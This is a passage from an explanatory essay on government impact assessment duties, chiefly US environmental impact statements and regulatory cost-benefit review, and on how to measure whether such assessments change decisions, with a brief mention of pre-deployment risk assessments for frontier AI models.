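# Mandatory impact assessments in government and what their record predicts for AI release reviews

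## What impact proofing duties are and how their effect is measured

Many governments require officials to assess a proposal's effects on a named concern, such as the environment, business costs, rural areas or equality between women and men, before they decide on it. Such a requirement is an impact proofing duty. The written analysis it produces is an impact assessment, whatever its official title. *General information*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, uses the term more broadly for the whole process of identifying the future consequences of an action. The document is easier to study than the process because a researcher can ask who read it and what they did next.

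Suppose a district council in Northern Ireland plans to close its village offices and handle applications through a website and one counter in the main town. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Rural Needs Act (Northern Ireland) 2016* obliges the council to have "due regard to rural needs" when it designs a public service. DAERA, the department in charge, suggests in *A Guide to the Rural Needs Act (NI) 2016 for Public Authorities* (2026) that officials ask whether people without good broadband or people who depend on buses will lose out, and whether a mobile service or a counter in the local library would work better. The council may find that one village has slow broadband and two buses a day, and send a van there on Tuesdays. It may also record the same findings and still close the office without providing a replacement.

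Either choice can be lawful because the duty is procedural. The decision-maker must assess and consider effects but remains free to go ahead. UK equality and rural law frames such duties as "due regard", which means properly considering an aim without having to achieve it. In the leading case, *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the High Court held that the duty does not require results, but that officials must fulfil it before and while they consider a policy, with rigour and an open mind. In a later case about police facial recognition, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, the judges added that once a public body has rigorously considered the effects, it decides how much weight to give them.

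Completing the paperwork is not enough to meet the duty. New Law Journal reports a 2011 ruling, on two English county councils, that having an equality impact assessment on file did not prove that anyone had given due regard. DAERA tells authorities the same about its own template. The Northern Irish Act carries no sanctions, but a resident can ask a court to review the decision. This gives the court a "power to stop", meaning the legal authority of a reviewer or court to block or delay a decision because of the assessment. Even if the court blocks the decision, the council can consider the matter properly and make the same decision again.

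### Four older duties

The environmental impact statement comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action with significant environmental effects, it must publish a detailed statement of those effects and of the alternatives. Other agencies and the public read the statement, and so do judges if someone sues.

Regulatory impact analysis requires the bodies that write rules to set out a draft rule's expected costs and benefits. In the United States, the analysis goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews significant rules before publication. A 2025 executive order extended OIRA's review to historically independent agencies, according to OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). The European Commission prepares an assessment for all major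 proposals. After an internal board screens the assessment, the Commission publishes it with the proposal, according to *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking*.

Rural proofing means checking how a policy will work in places with few people and long distances. In England, Defra's *The government's approach to rural proofing, 2025* (2025) describes a commitment covering every Whitehall department whose policies affect rural areas. Departments may include the analysis in a business case or another document. Northern Ireland made rural proofing a statutory duty, extended it to councils and other public bodies, and requires them to report each year to DAERA, which lays a report before the Assembly.

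Gender mainstreaming means pursuing equality between women and men in every policy area instead of leaving it to an equality ministry. The EU treaties require the Union to do this. The Commission includes the analysis in the assessment that also covers economic costs, and one internal board reads the whole document. In Great Britain, public authorities must have due regard to equality, a duty set out in the UK government's *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023). They usually document this in an equality impact assessment, written for the decision-maker and, in a dispute, for a court.

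### How an assessment can change a decision

A decision change is a difference in a proposal's design, conditions, timing or approval that would not have happened without the assessment. It can happen before officials file the assessment, while they are writing and reviewing it, or at the end.

An anticipatory change is one made beforehand to pass the assessment or avoid it. American environmental law gives agencies a strong reason to make such changes, because an agency can skip the full statement if it, or the company applying for a permit, commits to measures that bring the expected harm below the level the law calls significant. For example, an agency might move a planned road away from a wetland. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* describes a slower version of the same effect, in which an agency full of dam engineers has to hire fisheries scientists to write about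 fish, and the scientists bring their own priorities to planning meetings. Anticipatory change can also do harm. The same post says that some agencies avoid active forest management, which would reduce fire risk, because it might trigger a review.

The designers of these duties mostly expected them to work through revision during the assessment. Officials study the options and adopt a cheaper or less damaging one, or a reviewer sends the draft back. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists approval with changes as the most common result of White House review. But revision requires a proposal that is still open, and the studies collected in the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review covering five countries, repeatedly describe assessments that began after a ministry had settled on its preferred option.

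An assessment can lead to refusal or delay only if someone has the power to stop the decision. OIRA can hold a significant rule for 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a court can set a decision aside. Refusals and delays leave the clearest public record of any change to a decision, but in some fields they are rare. *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making* surveyed practitioners about 55 health impact assessments done in Australia and New Zealand between 2005 and 2009. They answered for 48, and none reported that an assessment had led to a decision being revoked or postponed.

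Critics of all these duties complain of box-ticking, which can be usefully defined as completing an assessment that neither changes the decision nor gives the decision-maker information they use. Critics often use the term more loosely, to mean only that the form was dull or the document too long. Under the narrower definition, a single piece of evidence can refute the charge, such as an earlier draft that was changed because of the assessment or a minute in which a minister relies on one of its findings. The length of the assessment does not determine whether it is box-ticking.

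A 2007 European review of health assessments, summarised by the Scottish Government, classified each one by whether the decision changed and whether the decision-makers acknowledged the assessment. If they read it, gave reasons for rejecting its advice and went ahead, they still used its information, so under this definition it was not box-ticking. If the plan changed but "the decision would have been made anyway", the change does not count, and the classification depends on whether anyone used the information. Finding arguments for a choice already made does not count as use, because it informs the audience and not the decision-maker. In a sample of 31 regulatory assessments from the EU and the UK, Dunlop and colleagues found political uses, such as controlling officials or managing conflict, in 13 and perfunctory use in 16, with some assessments in more than one class.

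### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe the decision that officials would have made without the duty. Drafts change for many reasons, including lobbying, litigation, second thoughts and a new minister, so a count of changes means little without a baseline. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) suggests how high that baseline can be. It compared 12,243 separate requirements in proposed US Environmental Protection Agency rules with their final versions to see whether public comments mattered. Requirements that drew five or more commenters changed 69.0% of the time, and the rest changed 51.5% of the time. Most of the revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed. Within a single rulemaking, the gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive. Public comments are a different input from impact assessments, but crediting an assessment with every later edit would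 be the same mistake as crediting comments with every revision.

Officials and consultants also tend to rate their own assessments as effective. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 44 of 47 respondents believed that the assessment had made a difference, and the researchers classed 65% as directly effective, which required only one adopted recommendation. Yet 10 of 43 respondents thought the same changes would have happened without it. The researchers acknowledged that they relied on perceptions and memories and that their sample leaned towards "the winners". *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments*, a synthesis of five evaluations, reports lower rates of direct effects: 30 of 81 cases in one American study and 11 of 23 in another, with some overlap between the two. On the other hand, surveys of decision-makers probably understate the long-term gains because, as the Scottish Government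 notes, policymakers bear the cost of assessments while the benefits spread widely. Its reviewers also remark that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise.

Changes made in anticipation of an impact assessment leave no trace in the files. A researcher who collects assessments sees only the proposals that still needed one. *Mitigation & NEPA*, a legal paper on how agencies reduce environmental harm, says that the duty changes what permit applicants propose in the first place, which makes its effect on the final decision difficult to assess.

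An invented example shows how far these problems can distort a measurement. Suppose a duty covers 100 proposals. Sponsors redesign 30 of them in advance, purely to avoid a full assessment, and file assessments for the other 70. Officials then revise 14 of the 70, but they would have revised 10 of those 14 anyway.

| What happens | Proposals | Changes a researcher sees | Changes owed to the duty |
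|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors redesign in advance and file nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Officials revise after filing, but would have done so anyway | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Officials revise after filing because of the assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Officials file and change nothing | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 14 of 70 filed (20%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

The visible rate is 20% and the true effect is 34%. The two errors run in opposite directions, but they are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The assessment made a difference in only 4 of the 70 filed proposals, about 6%, so the visible rate overstates the effect of the documents while understating the effect of the duty. The same 14 revisions in 70 files are also consistent with very different effects, which better counting of the files cannot distinguish. The duty achieved nothing if the 30 small projects had always been small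 and all 14 revisions would have happened anyway, but it changed 44 of 100 proposals if it caused every redesign and every revision.

Officials may also learn from one assessment and design the next proposal differently, an effect the table leaves out. The Scottish Government's review found that learning is the benefit the literature most often reports as working well. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 40 of 48 respondents thought decision-makers had become more aware of health assessment. However, greater awareness is easy to report, and it counts as a decision change only when a later proposal turns out differently.

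### Which evidence deserves more trust

Comparisons of draft and final texts are the best evidence of whether an assessment changed a decision, because they show what officials did without relying on anyone's memory. Haeder and Yackee, in *When US presidents push for regulatory reform*, used plagiarism software to identify White House edits to American rules. The method needs a baseline, and it misses changes that officials made before the first surviving draft in anticipation of the assessment. It also cannot separate a reviewer's use of the cost analysis from the reviewer's politics. Software also misjudges how much an edit changes the substance of a rule. Of 116 heavily discussed requirements, the program that Fan and Yao used classed 58 as merely edited. When the two researchers read them without seeing the program's labels, they put only 15 in that class, because many small changes of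 wording altered what a company would have to do.

Interviews are almost the only way to learn about projects that someone dropped or redesigned early, and the only way to ask what would have happened without the assessment. They are most useful when the person has no stake in the assessment or says something against their own interest, as when an official admits that the decision was made before the assessment.

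Court records are reliable on refusal and delay, and the dates and reasons are public. But they cover only the decisions that somebody could afford to challenge, and judges usually rule on whether the agency did enough analysis, not on whether the analysis changed anything. Karkkainen also argues in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that agencies afraid of being sued substitute quantity for quality in their documents.

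Scorecards of document quality, in which researchers grade assessments against a checklist, are weaker evidence. They measure whether officials followed the procedure, and Cashmore et al. (2004) observed that research on environmental assessment had overwhelmingly measured this and neglected whether the process achieved its purposes. Low scores are more informative than high ones. An assessment that never mentions gender, for example, can hardly have changed a policy's effect on women, but one that mentions it may not have changed anything either. Smismans and Minto, in *Are integrated impact assessments the way forward for mainstreaming*, found that only 3 of 35 Commission assessments referred to all six objectives that the treaties require in every policy, which include gender equality.

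The last type of evidence is self-reports, meaning the annual returns, case studies and surveys in which people describe the influence of assessments they carried out. Self-reports can show that a change was possible and where to look for it, but a high percentage in one is weak evidence of how often such changes happen. The Scottish Government's *Approaches to rural proofing* found that many places lack even this kind of reporting on impact.

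A forecast audit checks whether the effects that an assessment predicted later occurred. It is not part of the ranking because a forecast's accuracy does not show whether it influenced a decision. Officials can ignore an accurate forecast or change their minds because of a wrong one.

Rules for artificial intelligence have added a newer, related document, the pre-deployment risk assessment for frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The assessment evaluates the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the release decision, in which the developer chooses whether to release the model, and to whom, when and with what safeguards.

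## Environmental impact statements in the United States

Congress passed NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, in December 1969 with very little debate, and Richard Nixon signed it on New Year's Day 1970. Members never discussed whether judges would review the studies it required. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, recount that Congress replaced a requirement for environmental "findings" with one for a "statement" late in the process, and gave almost no detail about what a statement should contain. One congressional staffer later said the law would not have passed if members had understood what it would do. Agencies, judges and a small White House office, the Council on Environmental Quality, worked out the procedure over the following decade, and in 1978 the Council put most of it into binding rules.

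### From the trigger to the record of decision

Under the Act, a "major Federal action" includes funding a project, leasing federal land or granting a permit, as well as building something directly, so private companies' projects can need review too. A solar farm on federal desert needs an environmental review, but one in a farmer's field with no federal money or permit does not.

Most actions get only a brief review. Each agency keeps a list of categorical exclusions, which are kinds of action it has already judged to have no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. An official checks that the proposal fits a category on the list and that nothing about the case is unusual, then approves it. The Department of Energy can do this in a day or two, while the Forest Service takes 177 days on average. Congress has also written some exclusions into law, including one for certain oil and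 gas wells.

If no exclusion fits and officials are unsure how serious the effects will be, they write an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. If the effects would not be significant, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. The agency can also reach this finding by attaching conditions that reduce the harm, which practitioners call a mitigated finding. The Bureau of Indian Affairs takes about a month to complete an assessment, and the Forest Service takes about 18 months.

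When significant effects remain, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement. Suppose a highway agency wants a new road through a valley. It publishes a notice of intent in the *Federal Register* and asks the public which effects and routes it should study. It then drafts a statement comparing the valley road with other ways of meeting the same need, such as a ridge route or widening the existing road, and with "no action", or carrying on as before. Under the 1978 rules it had to publish this draft, take comments, respond to them and revise the draft into a final statement. Finally, the agency issues a record of decision, which announces what it has chosen and why. It can choose the valley road even if its own statement shows that the ridge route would do less harm. It can also combine features of several options, as long as the result falls within the range it studied.

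Few actions reach that stage. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) compares an estimate from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, with figures from three agencies.

| Level of review | Government-wide estimate | Department of Energy | Forest Service | Bureau of Land Management, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 95% | 95% | 78% | 63.1% |
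| Environmental assessment | nearly 5% | 2.6% | 20% | 36.5% |
| Environmental impact statement | under 1% | 2.4% | 2% | 0.4% |

The figures in the government-wide column are rough because nobody keeps a central count of exclusions or short assessments. Ruple and Race started from the Environmental Protection Agency's count of draft and final statements, which averaged 513 a year between 2001 and 2013. If those make up 1% of all reviews, agencies complete about 51,300 a year. Two other legal scholars, David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, put the total closer to 145,000.

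### How judges made the duty enforceable

The statute contains no penalties and names no enforcer, but in 1971 opponents of a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland persuaded the federal appeals court in Washington to enforce it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had told its licensing boards that they need not consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them at the hearing. The court ruled that this made a mockery of the Act. It held that courts should strictly enforce the law's procedural requirements but rarely overturn a decision that an agency made after following them.

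That ruling gave opponents of a project a way to stop it, at least for a while. They can ask a federal court to review an exclusion, a finding of no significant impact or a record of decision. A judge who finds the analysis inadequate can return it to the agency, cancel the approval or halt the work until the agency corrects the analysis.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency that has properly identified the environmental costs of a project may decide that something else matters more. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and a lower court had ruled that it needed a finished plan for protecting the local deer and air quality. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Forest Service had to discuss how it might reduce the harm but did not have to complete or adopt a plan for doing so.

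Even so, lower courts kept asking agencies for more analysis until the Supreme Court told them to stop in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. Wedeking (2025), a critic of the older case law, notes that the Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings, reviewed more than 1,900 comments and produced a 3,600-page statement. The appeals court in Washington still ruled the statement inadequate because the Board had not done enough to analyse the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, holding that the Board did not have to study separate projects over which it had no authority, and that judges should give agencies wide latitude over how far an analysis goes.

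The justices also said that a gap in a statement does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after filling the gap. This point matters more for measuring effects, because judges had mostly asked whether the agency did the work and may now also ask whether doing it would have made a difference. That is close to asking for proof that the decision would have changed, which a challenger will usually find hard to provide. The appeals court in Washington has taken a similar approach in a case about a construction project at a small Connecticut airport. In the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, the judges wrote that the challengers' theories "would require us to override reasonable agency judgments or explanations".

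Court orders can also come too late to stop a project. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from the Institute for Progress, describes a 7.76-mile power line across Virginia's James River that took more than seven years to permit and began carrying electricity in February 2019. The Army Corps of Engineers had approved it based on a short assessment. A few days after the power came on, the appeals court in Washington ruled that the Corps should have written a full statement, but the towers stayed up. Both sides of the NEPA debate can cite this case, because the company waited years for a permit and the opponents won a full study only after the line was built. The Institute wants Congress to let approvals stay in force by default while agencies correct their analysis.

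### Changes that come before a full statement

Most reviews end before a researcher could compare a draft statement with a final one, so much of the law's effect, if it has one, must come earlier. In his talk *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom*, Gerrard (2009), an environmental lawyer with long experience of these reviews, argues that statements most affect the people who write them. He believes few senior officials read beyond the executive summary. Courts have rarely if ever let litigants ask an official under oath whether the official read the document.

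Gerrard describes two mechanisms, both involving anticipatory change. In the "near miss", the project team discovers early that its site would need an awkward permit, for example to fill a wetland under the Clean Water Act. Applicants for contentious projects dread the permit process, so the team moves or redesigns the project while that is still cheap. The Clean Water Act deserves some of the credit in this example because it creates the permit requirement the team wants to avoid. NEPA contributes by making someone examine the site early enough to change the project.

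The other mechanism, which he calls the "tourniquet", needs no other statute. If only one or two harms would force the agency to write a full statement, the developer agrees to mitigate them and the agency issues a mitigated finding. A quarry company might agree to stop blasting in the nesting season, for instance, and save several years. Gerrard compares this to a plea bargain, because it lets most projects through without a trial. Developers agree to these changes to avoid a full statement, so a rule that made full statements quick and easy would also weaken their incentive to mitigate.

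He relies on what he and his colleagues have seen in practice and offers no count. Mandelker is less enthusiastic in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (2010). He reports a claim that agencies adopt mitigated findings 90% of the time, calls them the strategy of choice for complying with the law, and points out that the statute never mentions them. Which view is right depends on whether developers keep their promises. If the quarry does stop blasting in the nesting season, the birds are better off than they would have been under a full statement that nobody acted on, but if it keeps blasting because nobody checks, the agency has avoided the statement with no benefit to the birds.

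According to Bennon and Wilson, the number of full statements fell from 1,776 in 1976 to 577 in 1984, and agencies completed between 120 and 167 reviews a year from 2010 to 2018. Gerrard's mechanisms would produce a fall like that, but so would a drop in dam and motorway building, or more exclusions from Congress. Agencies have also divided large projects into smaller pieces so that no single piece looks significant, which reduces the number of statements without changing the projects themselves.

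### What full statements changed

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, and the Forest Service. Mandelker regards it as the most careful and comprehensive review of the law's influence on federal agencies. According to Mandelker, Taylor attributed success or failure to how independent and influential each agency's environmental analysts were, and to whether pressure from inside and outside the agency combined to support them. If so, the same statute can change decisions in one office and only produce paperwork in another. Legal Planet notes that this effect is indirect, since the statute neither sets environmental standards nor explicitly calls for such changes in agencies.

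Mandelker reports that most of the many later studies found a "moderately positive effect", but he does not quantify it. The agencies that Taylor studied were adjusting to a new law in the 1970s, when hiring a first biologist could change a great deal.

*NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) measures how federal land plans changed during environmental review. The Bureau of Land Management, which administers more land than any other federal agency, writes long-term plans that work rather like zoning. They set where companies may drill and where people may drive off the road, and every revision requires a full environmental impact statement. Ruple and Capone studied 16 revisions completed in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming between 2004 and 2014. To see when the changes were made, they recorded the rules already in force, the draft, the final statement and the approved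 plan for each revision. The figures below are averages per plan.

| | Existing rules | Approved plan | Change already in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acres open to cross-country driving | 616,202 | 205,709 | 408,564 of 410,493 |
| Acres open to drilling on standard terms | 567,856 | 421,125 | 93,409 of 146,731 |
| Acres where drillers may not occupy the surface | 209,533 | 359,017 | 100,924 of 149,484 |
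| Acres closed to drilling | 171,845 | 245,063 | 46,267 of 73,218 |
| Wells expected | 2,230 | 2,285 | 15 of 55 |

Protection increased substantially, but the expected number of wells did not fall. Ruple and Capone suggest this is because companies already held leases on most of the promising land under the old terms, and because drillers can now reach oil and gas beneath a protected area by drilling sideways from outside it.

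The comparison does not show how much of this change the assessment caused, because it starts from the existing rules, which were often many years old, rather than from the plan the Bureau would have written without the duty. Almost all of the change in off-road driving, and more than 60% of each change in the drilling rules, was made before the public saw a draft. Staff may have written a more careful plan because they knew they would have to publish its effects. The timing is equally consistent with the Bureau opening the revision because it had already decided to tighten the rules, and presidential orders on off-road vehicles were already pushing it to do so. Ruple and Capone accept that other environmental laws account for part of the change.

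The statistical results are also fragile. The researchers tested 14 measures without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as preliminary. The strictest common correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036 (0.05 divided by 14). Only the fall in land open to off-road driving, with a p-value of 0.0026, would still be statistically significant.

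Their earlier study of oil and gas projects in the same four states used a better baseline, the developer's initial proposal. Between proposal and final decision, emissions of three pollutants fell by 23% or more, and impacts fell further when the agency had studied a wider range of alternatives. Developers who expect to bargain may ask for more than they want, which would make the reduction look larger than it is.

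For public comment there is a much larger sample. Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 statements spanning 22 years and concluded that comments led to substantive changes of decision in 62% of them. Their other percentages count different things:

- Agencies modified the alternatives in 78 statements and credited public comments in 69 of these. The 69 are 64% of all 108 statements, and 88% of the 78.
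- They modified their mitigation plans in 45 statements, or 42%, and credited comments every time.
- They selected a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 statements, or 20%, and again credited comments every time. Stava and colleagues also report that comments led to "an entirely new preferred alternative" in 11% of cases. The 11% cannot be the same count as the 21, and presumably applies a narrower definition of "entirely new".

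The overall figure of 62% is lower than the 64% for modified alternatives, so some changes to the alternatives must not have counted as changes to the decision. This is sensible, since an agency can add an option to the document, study it and still choose the one it originally preferred.

The bigger weakness is that the agencies themselves credited the changes to comments. An agency has to respond to its commenters, and a record of listening to them helps if someone sues. It gains nothing by writing that a route moved because of a budget cut or a senator's phone call. Agencies named the same cause in 45 of 45 cases, and again in 21 of 21, which may reflect how they write statements more than why they change plans. The proposed environmental rules that Fan and Yao studied also changed about half the time when few or no commenters had addressed them, so some of the changes in Stava's study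 would probably have happened without any comments.

Another study of the same law, *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, found otherwise. It used text-mining software to test whether commenters' concerns shifted the emphasis between draft and final statements for water and energy projects, and found no substantive change. Both results can be true, because an agency can move a road half a mile away from a marsh without changing how many words of the statement are about wetlands. Software that measures emphasis will miss that kind of change, and a reader who relies on the agency's explanations will attribute too many changes to comments.

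Comments do not always protect the environment either. In the 16 plans Ruple and Capone studied, the average area under one special environmental designation fell by 18%, and all of the decline came after the draft, though the change varied too much to be statistically significant. They suspect that the Bureau gave way to comments from the State of Utah, which opposes such designations. In several cases the Bureau then protected the same land under a different label.

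Barker and Wood (1999) evaluated a similar duty in eight European Union countries and also found that assessment commonly led to modifications, mostly modest ones. The pattern in the United States is similar. Even by their own account, American agencies altered mitigation or the design of options two or three times as often as they switched to a different preferred option.

### What the process costs

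In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, most of them shorter than 15 pages. Bennon and Wilson report that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus another 1,042 pages of appendices. Between 2003 and 2012, the Department of Energy paid an average of $5.8 million for a statement and $110,000 for a short assessment. A few very expensive statements raised the first average.

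The 1,161 statements that agencies across the government completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.6 years from notice of intent to record of decision, and a mean of 4.5 years. A quarter took more than six years, and four statements took more than 17. Ruple and Race point out that these totals include delays that NEPA did not cause, such as when applicants change their plans, money runs out, surveys have to wait or presidents change priorities.

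Lawsuits are the most disputed burden of environmental review, and the two sides cite figures that seem to conflict. Ruple and Race found that challengers took about one in 450 decisions to court, while Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 28% of major projects.

Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. Ruple and Race divided about 115 lawsuits a year by some 51,000 decisions, which gives a rate of one in 450. Nearly all of those decisions were exclusions for actions such as routine maintenance, which people rarely sue over. Bennon and Wilson looked only at 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full statement between 2010 and 2018, and found lawsuits against 100 of them (28%), 89 of which included a NEPA claim. If opponents sued over 28% of the roughly 240 final statements that agencies complete each year, there would be 67 lawsuits. That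 is a high rate for developers of projects such as power lines, but only one lawsuit for every 760 decisions overall. With Adelman and Glicksman's higher count of decisions, the rate of one in 450 would fall to about one in 1,260.

The smaller rate is relevant to the total burden on agencies and courts, but for someone deciding whether to finance a large project, the 28% rate or the rate for that type of project is more useful. Opponents sued over 64% of the solar projects in the sample and 38% of the wind projects, compared with 26% of new highways.

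A count of lawsuits also leaves out the concessions governments make to avoid or settle them. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a motorway underground, signed more than 1,500 mitigation agreements to keep opponents out of court, and these accounted for half of the project's cost. In Los Angeles, opponents of the Century Freeway won an injunction in 1972 under NEPA and a similar state law. The state settled in 1979 with promises that included new housing expected to cost $300 million, when the road's original budget was $500 million. The freeway opened in 1993. These are very large decision changes, though much of what the opponents obtained had little to do with the environmental findings.

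Fear of lawsuits also affects how officials use the assessment. Bennon and Wilson cite a 2010 survey of Forest Service staff about how they decided whether a project needed a full statement. Staff often ranked the likely environmental impact below the chance of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention. Officials with these priorities will write long documents to satisfy a judge, whether or not the documents help the forest.

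### The cutback of 2025 and 2026

Congress began shortening the process before the current administration did. In 2023 it limited full statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex proposals, and short assessments to one year and 75 pages. A 2025 law lets a project's sponsor pay a fee to halve those deadlines. On his first day back in office, President Trump told the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its government-wide rules. The Council withdrew them through an interim rule in February 2025 and made that rule final in January 2026. The statute still requires agencies to write statements, but each agency now follows its own procedures.

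Many agencies issued new procedures in the summer of 2025. The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2025) and other groups objected that 16 agencies had put several hundred pages of changes into effect immediately and given the public 30 days to comment afterwards. The groups feared that agencies would now choose whether to disclose effects or seek public input. The Interior Department no longer has to publish a draft statement for comment. It aims to finish a full statement in about 28 days for energy and mining projects that it treats as emergencies.

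If Stava and colleagues are right about the influence of comments, dropping the draft would remove the stage at which most of the changes they found happened. If most change comes earlier, as in the 16 land-use plans, dropping it would matter less, provided that staff still expect someone outside the agency to read their work. Without that expectation, they may take less care early on.

The 1978 rules limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusual proposals, but the statements went on to average 661 pages. The 2023 limits do not cover appendices, so the extra pages will probably go there.

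The deadlines are more likely to constrain agencies, but it is uncertain whether they save time. In Ruple and Capone's sample, three plans needed a supplementary statement to repair a defect. On average, those three reached the draft stage 443 days sooner than the others but finished 363 days later. Ruple and Race found that agencies that prepare statements faster tend to face more lawsuits, and they conclude that speed may be a false economy. They studied only eight agencies, however, so the pattern could easily be chance.

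A rough calculation suggests that it may be too pessimistic to expect lawsuits to cancel out the time saved by faster preparation. The median lawsuit lasts 23 months, so a project with a 28% chance of being sued faces an expected delay of a little over six months. Cutting a year from the preparation would save time overall unless it raised the chance of a lawsuit by more than 50 percentage points. This leaves out the time an agency needs to redo its work after losing, and it assumes that every month costs the same, which is untrue once construction has started. The rulings since *Seven County* should further reduce the risk to agencies of shortening the preparation.

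There is little evidence yet of how the cutback has affected decisions. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 substantive court rulings on NEPA in 2025, and agencies won 24 of them outright. That is similar to their earlier record. Adelman and Glicksman found that between 2001 and 2015 environmental groups won 35% of their cases in the trial courts and 27% on appeal, and other challengers won about half as often. Most of the 2025 rulings concerned documents agencies wrote under the old rules, and some came before the Supreme Court decided *Seven County* at the end of May.

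## Regulatory impact analysis in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, regulatory impact analysis rests mainly on presidential orders and the president's staff enforce it, whereas judges made the environmental impact statement enforceable. Ronald Reagan signed an order in 1981 that required executive agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of each major new rule. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, and later presidents kept the requirement. The European Commission began assessing its major proposals in the early 2000s and also checks the work internally.

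### Review in the White House

A rule needs a full analysis if it is "economically significant", which broadly means that its costs or other economic effects exceed $100 million a year. The agency has to assess the problem it wants to solve and its cause, identify alternative solutions, and estimate the benefits and costs of each (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, 2024). The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, tells agencies in its guidance to quantify these benefits and costs where they can.

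The agency sends the draft rule and its analysis to OIRA, part of the budget office, before publishing a proposal and again before issuing the final rule. OIRA's staff can accept the draft, negotiate changes or return it for reconsideration. Hahn and Tetlock (2008) report in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* that OIRA reviewed 600 rules in 2006 and took 56 days on average. It accepted 69% of the rules with changes and 27% without. Agencies withdrew the remaining 4% or had submitted them improperly. These figures do not show who asked for each change or whether it concerned costs and benefits, since OIRA also passes on other departments' objections.

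Formal returns are rare, and a return does not prove that the analysis mattered. In September 2011 OIRA's head, Cass Sunstein, returned the Environmental Protection Agency's draft of a stricter limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog. President Obama said he wanted to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. The Supreme Court reads the Clean Air Act as barring the agency from considering costs when it sets this limit, so the cost estimates could not formally have been the reason for the return.

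Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue over a poor analysis, but judges can consider the analysis as part of the agency's record when deciding whether a rule is arbitrary. Some have struck down rules because an agency ignored an important cost, benefit or alternative. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court's majority and dissenters agreed that agencies should normally consider costs if the statute lets them.

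### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants 100 factories to fit filters to their chimneys. The filters cost $700,000 each, or $70 million in total, and the government must spend another $30 million on a monitoring network. Cleaner air around each factory is worth $100,000 a year for 15 years, so the total benefit is $10 million a year. Simply adding up the 15 years gives benefits of $150 million against costs of $100 million.

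Economists do not use the simple sum, because people value a benefit today more than the same benefit in ten years. They discount each future benefit by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until it arrives. For a constant annual benefit B over 15 years and an immediate cost C, this gives:

net benefit = B × [1 − (1 + r)^−15] / r − C

At a rate of 3%, the agency multiplies the annual benefit by 11.94. At 7%, it multiplies it by 9.11.

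The agency must also choose a baseline, its estimate of what would happen without the rule. Perhaps no factory would fit a filter, or perhaps half would because their states already plan to require it. In the second case, the agency can attribute only half the benefits and half the filter costs to the rule, but the monitoring network costs the same.

| Baseline | Cost | Net benefit at 3% | Net benefit at 7% |
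|---|---|---|---|
| No factory would fit a filter without the rule | $100m | +$19.4m | −$8.9m |
| Half the factories would fit one anyway | $65m | −$5.3m | −$19.5m |

The rule passes in only one of the four cells. With the more favourable baseline, it breaks even at a discount rate of about 5.6%. An official could justify either adopting or rejecting the rule without falsifying any number, just by choosing among defensible baselines and discount rates.

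Presidents have also changed the discount rate. The budget office's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration's 2023 revision set a main rate of 2%, at which the filter rule would show a gain of $28.5 million on the favourable baseline. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump told the budget office to restore the 2003 version. The economic case for a rule could therefore have changed twice in under two years solely because the rate changed.

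### Rules that analysis changed

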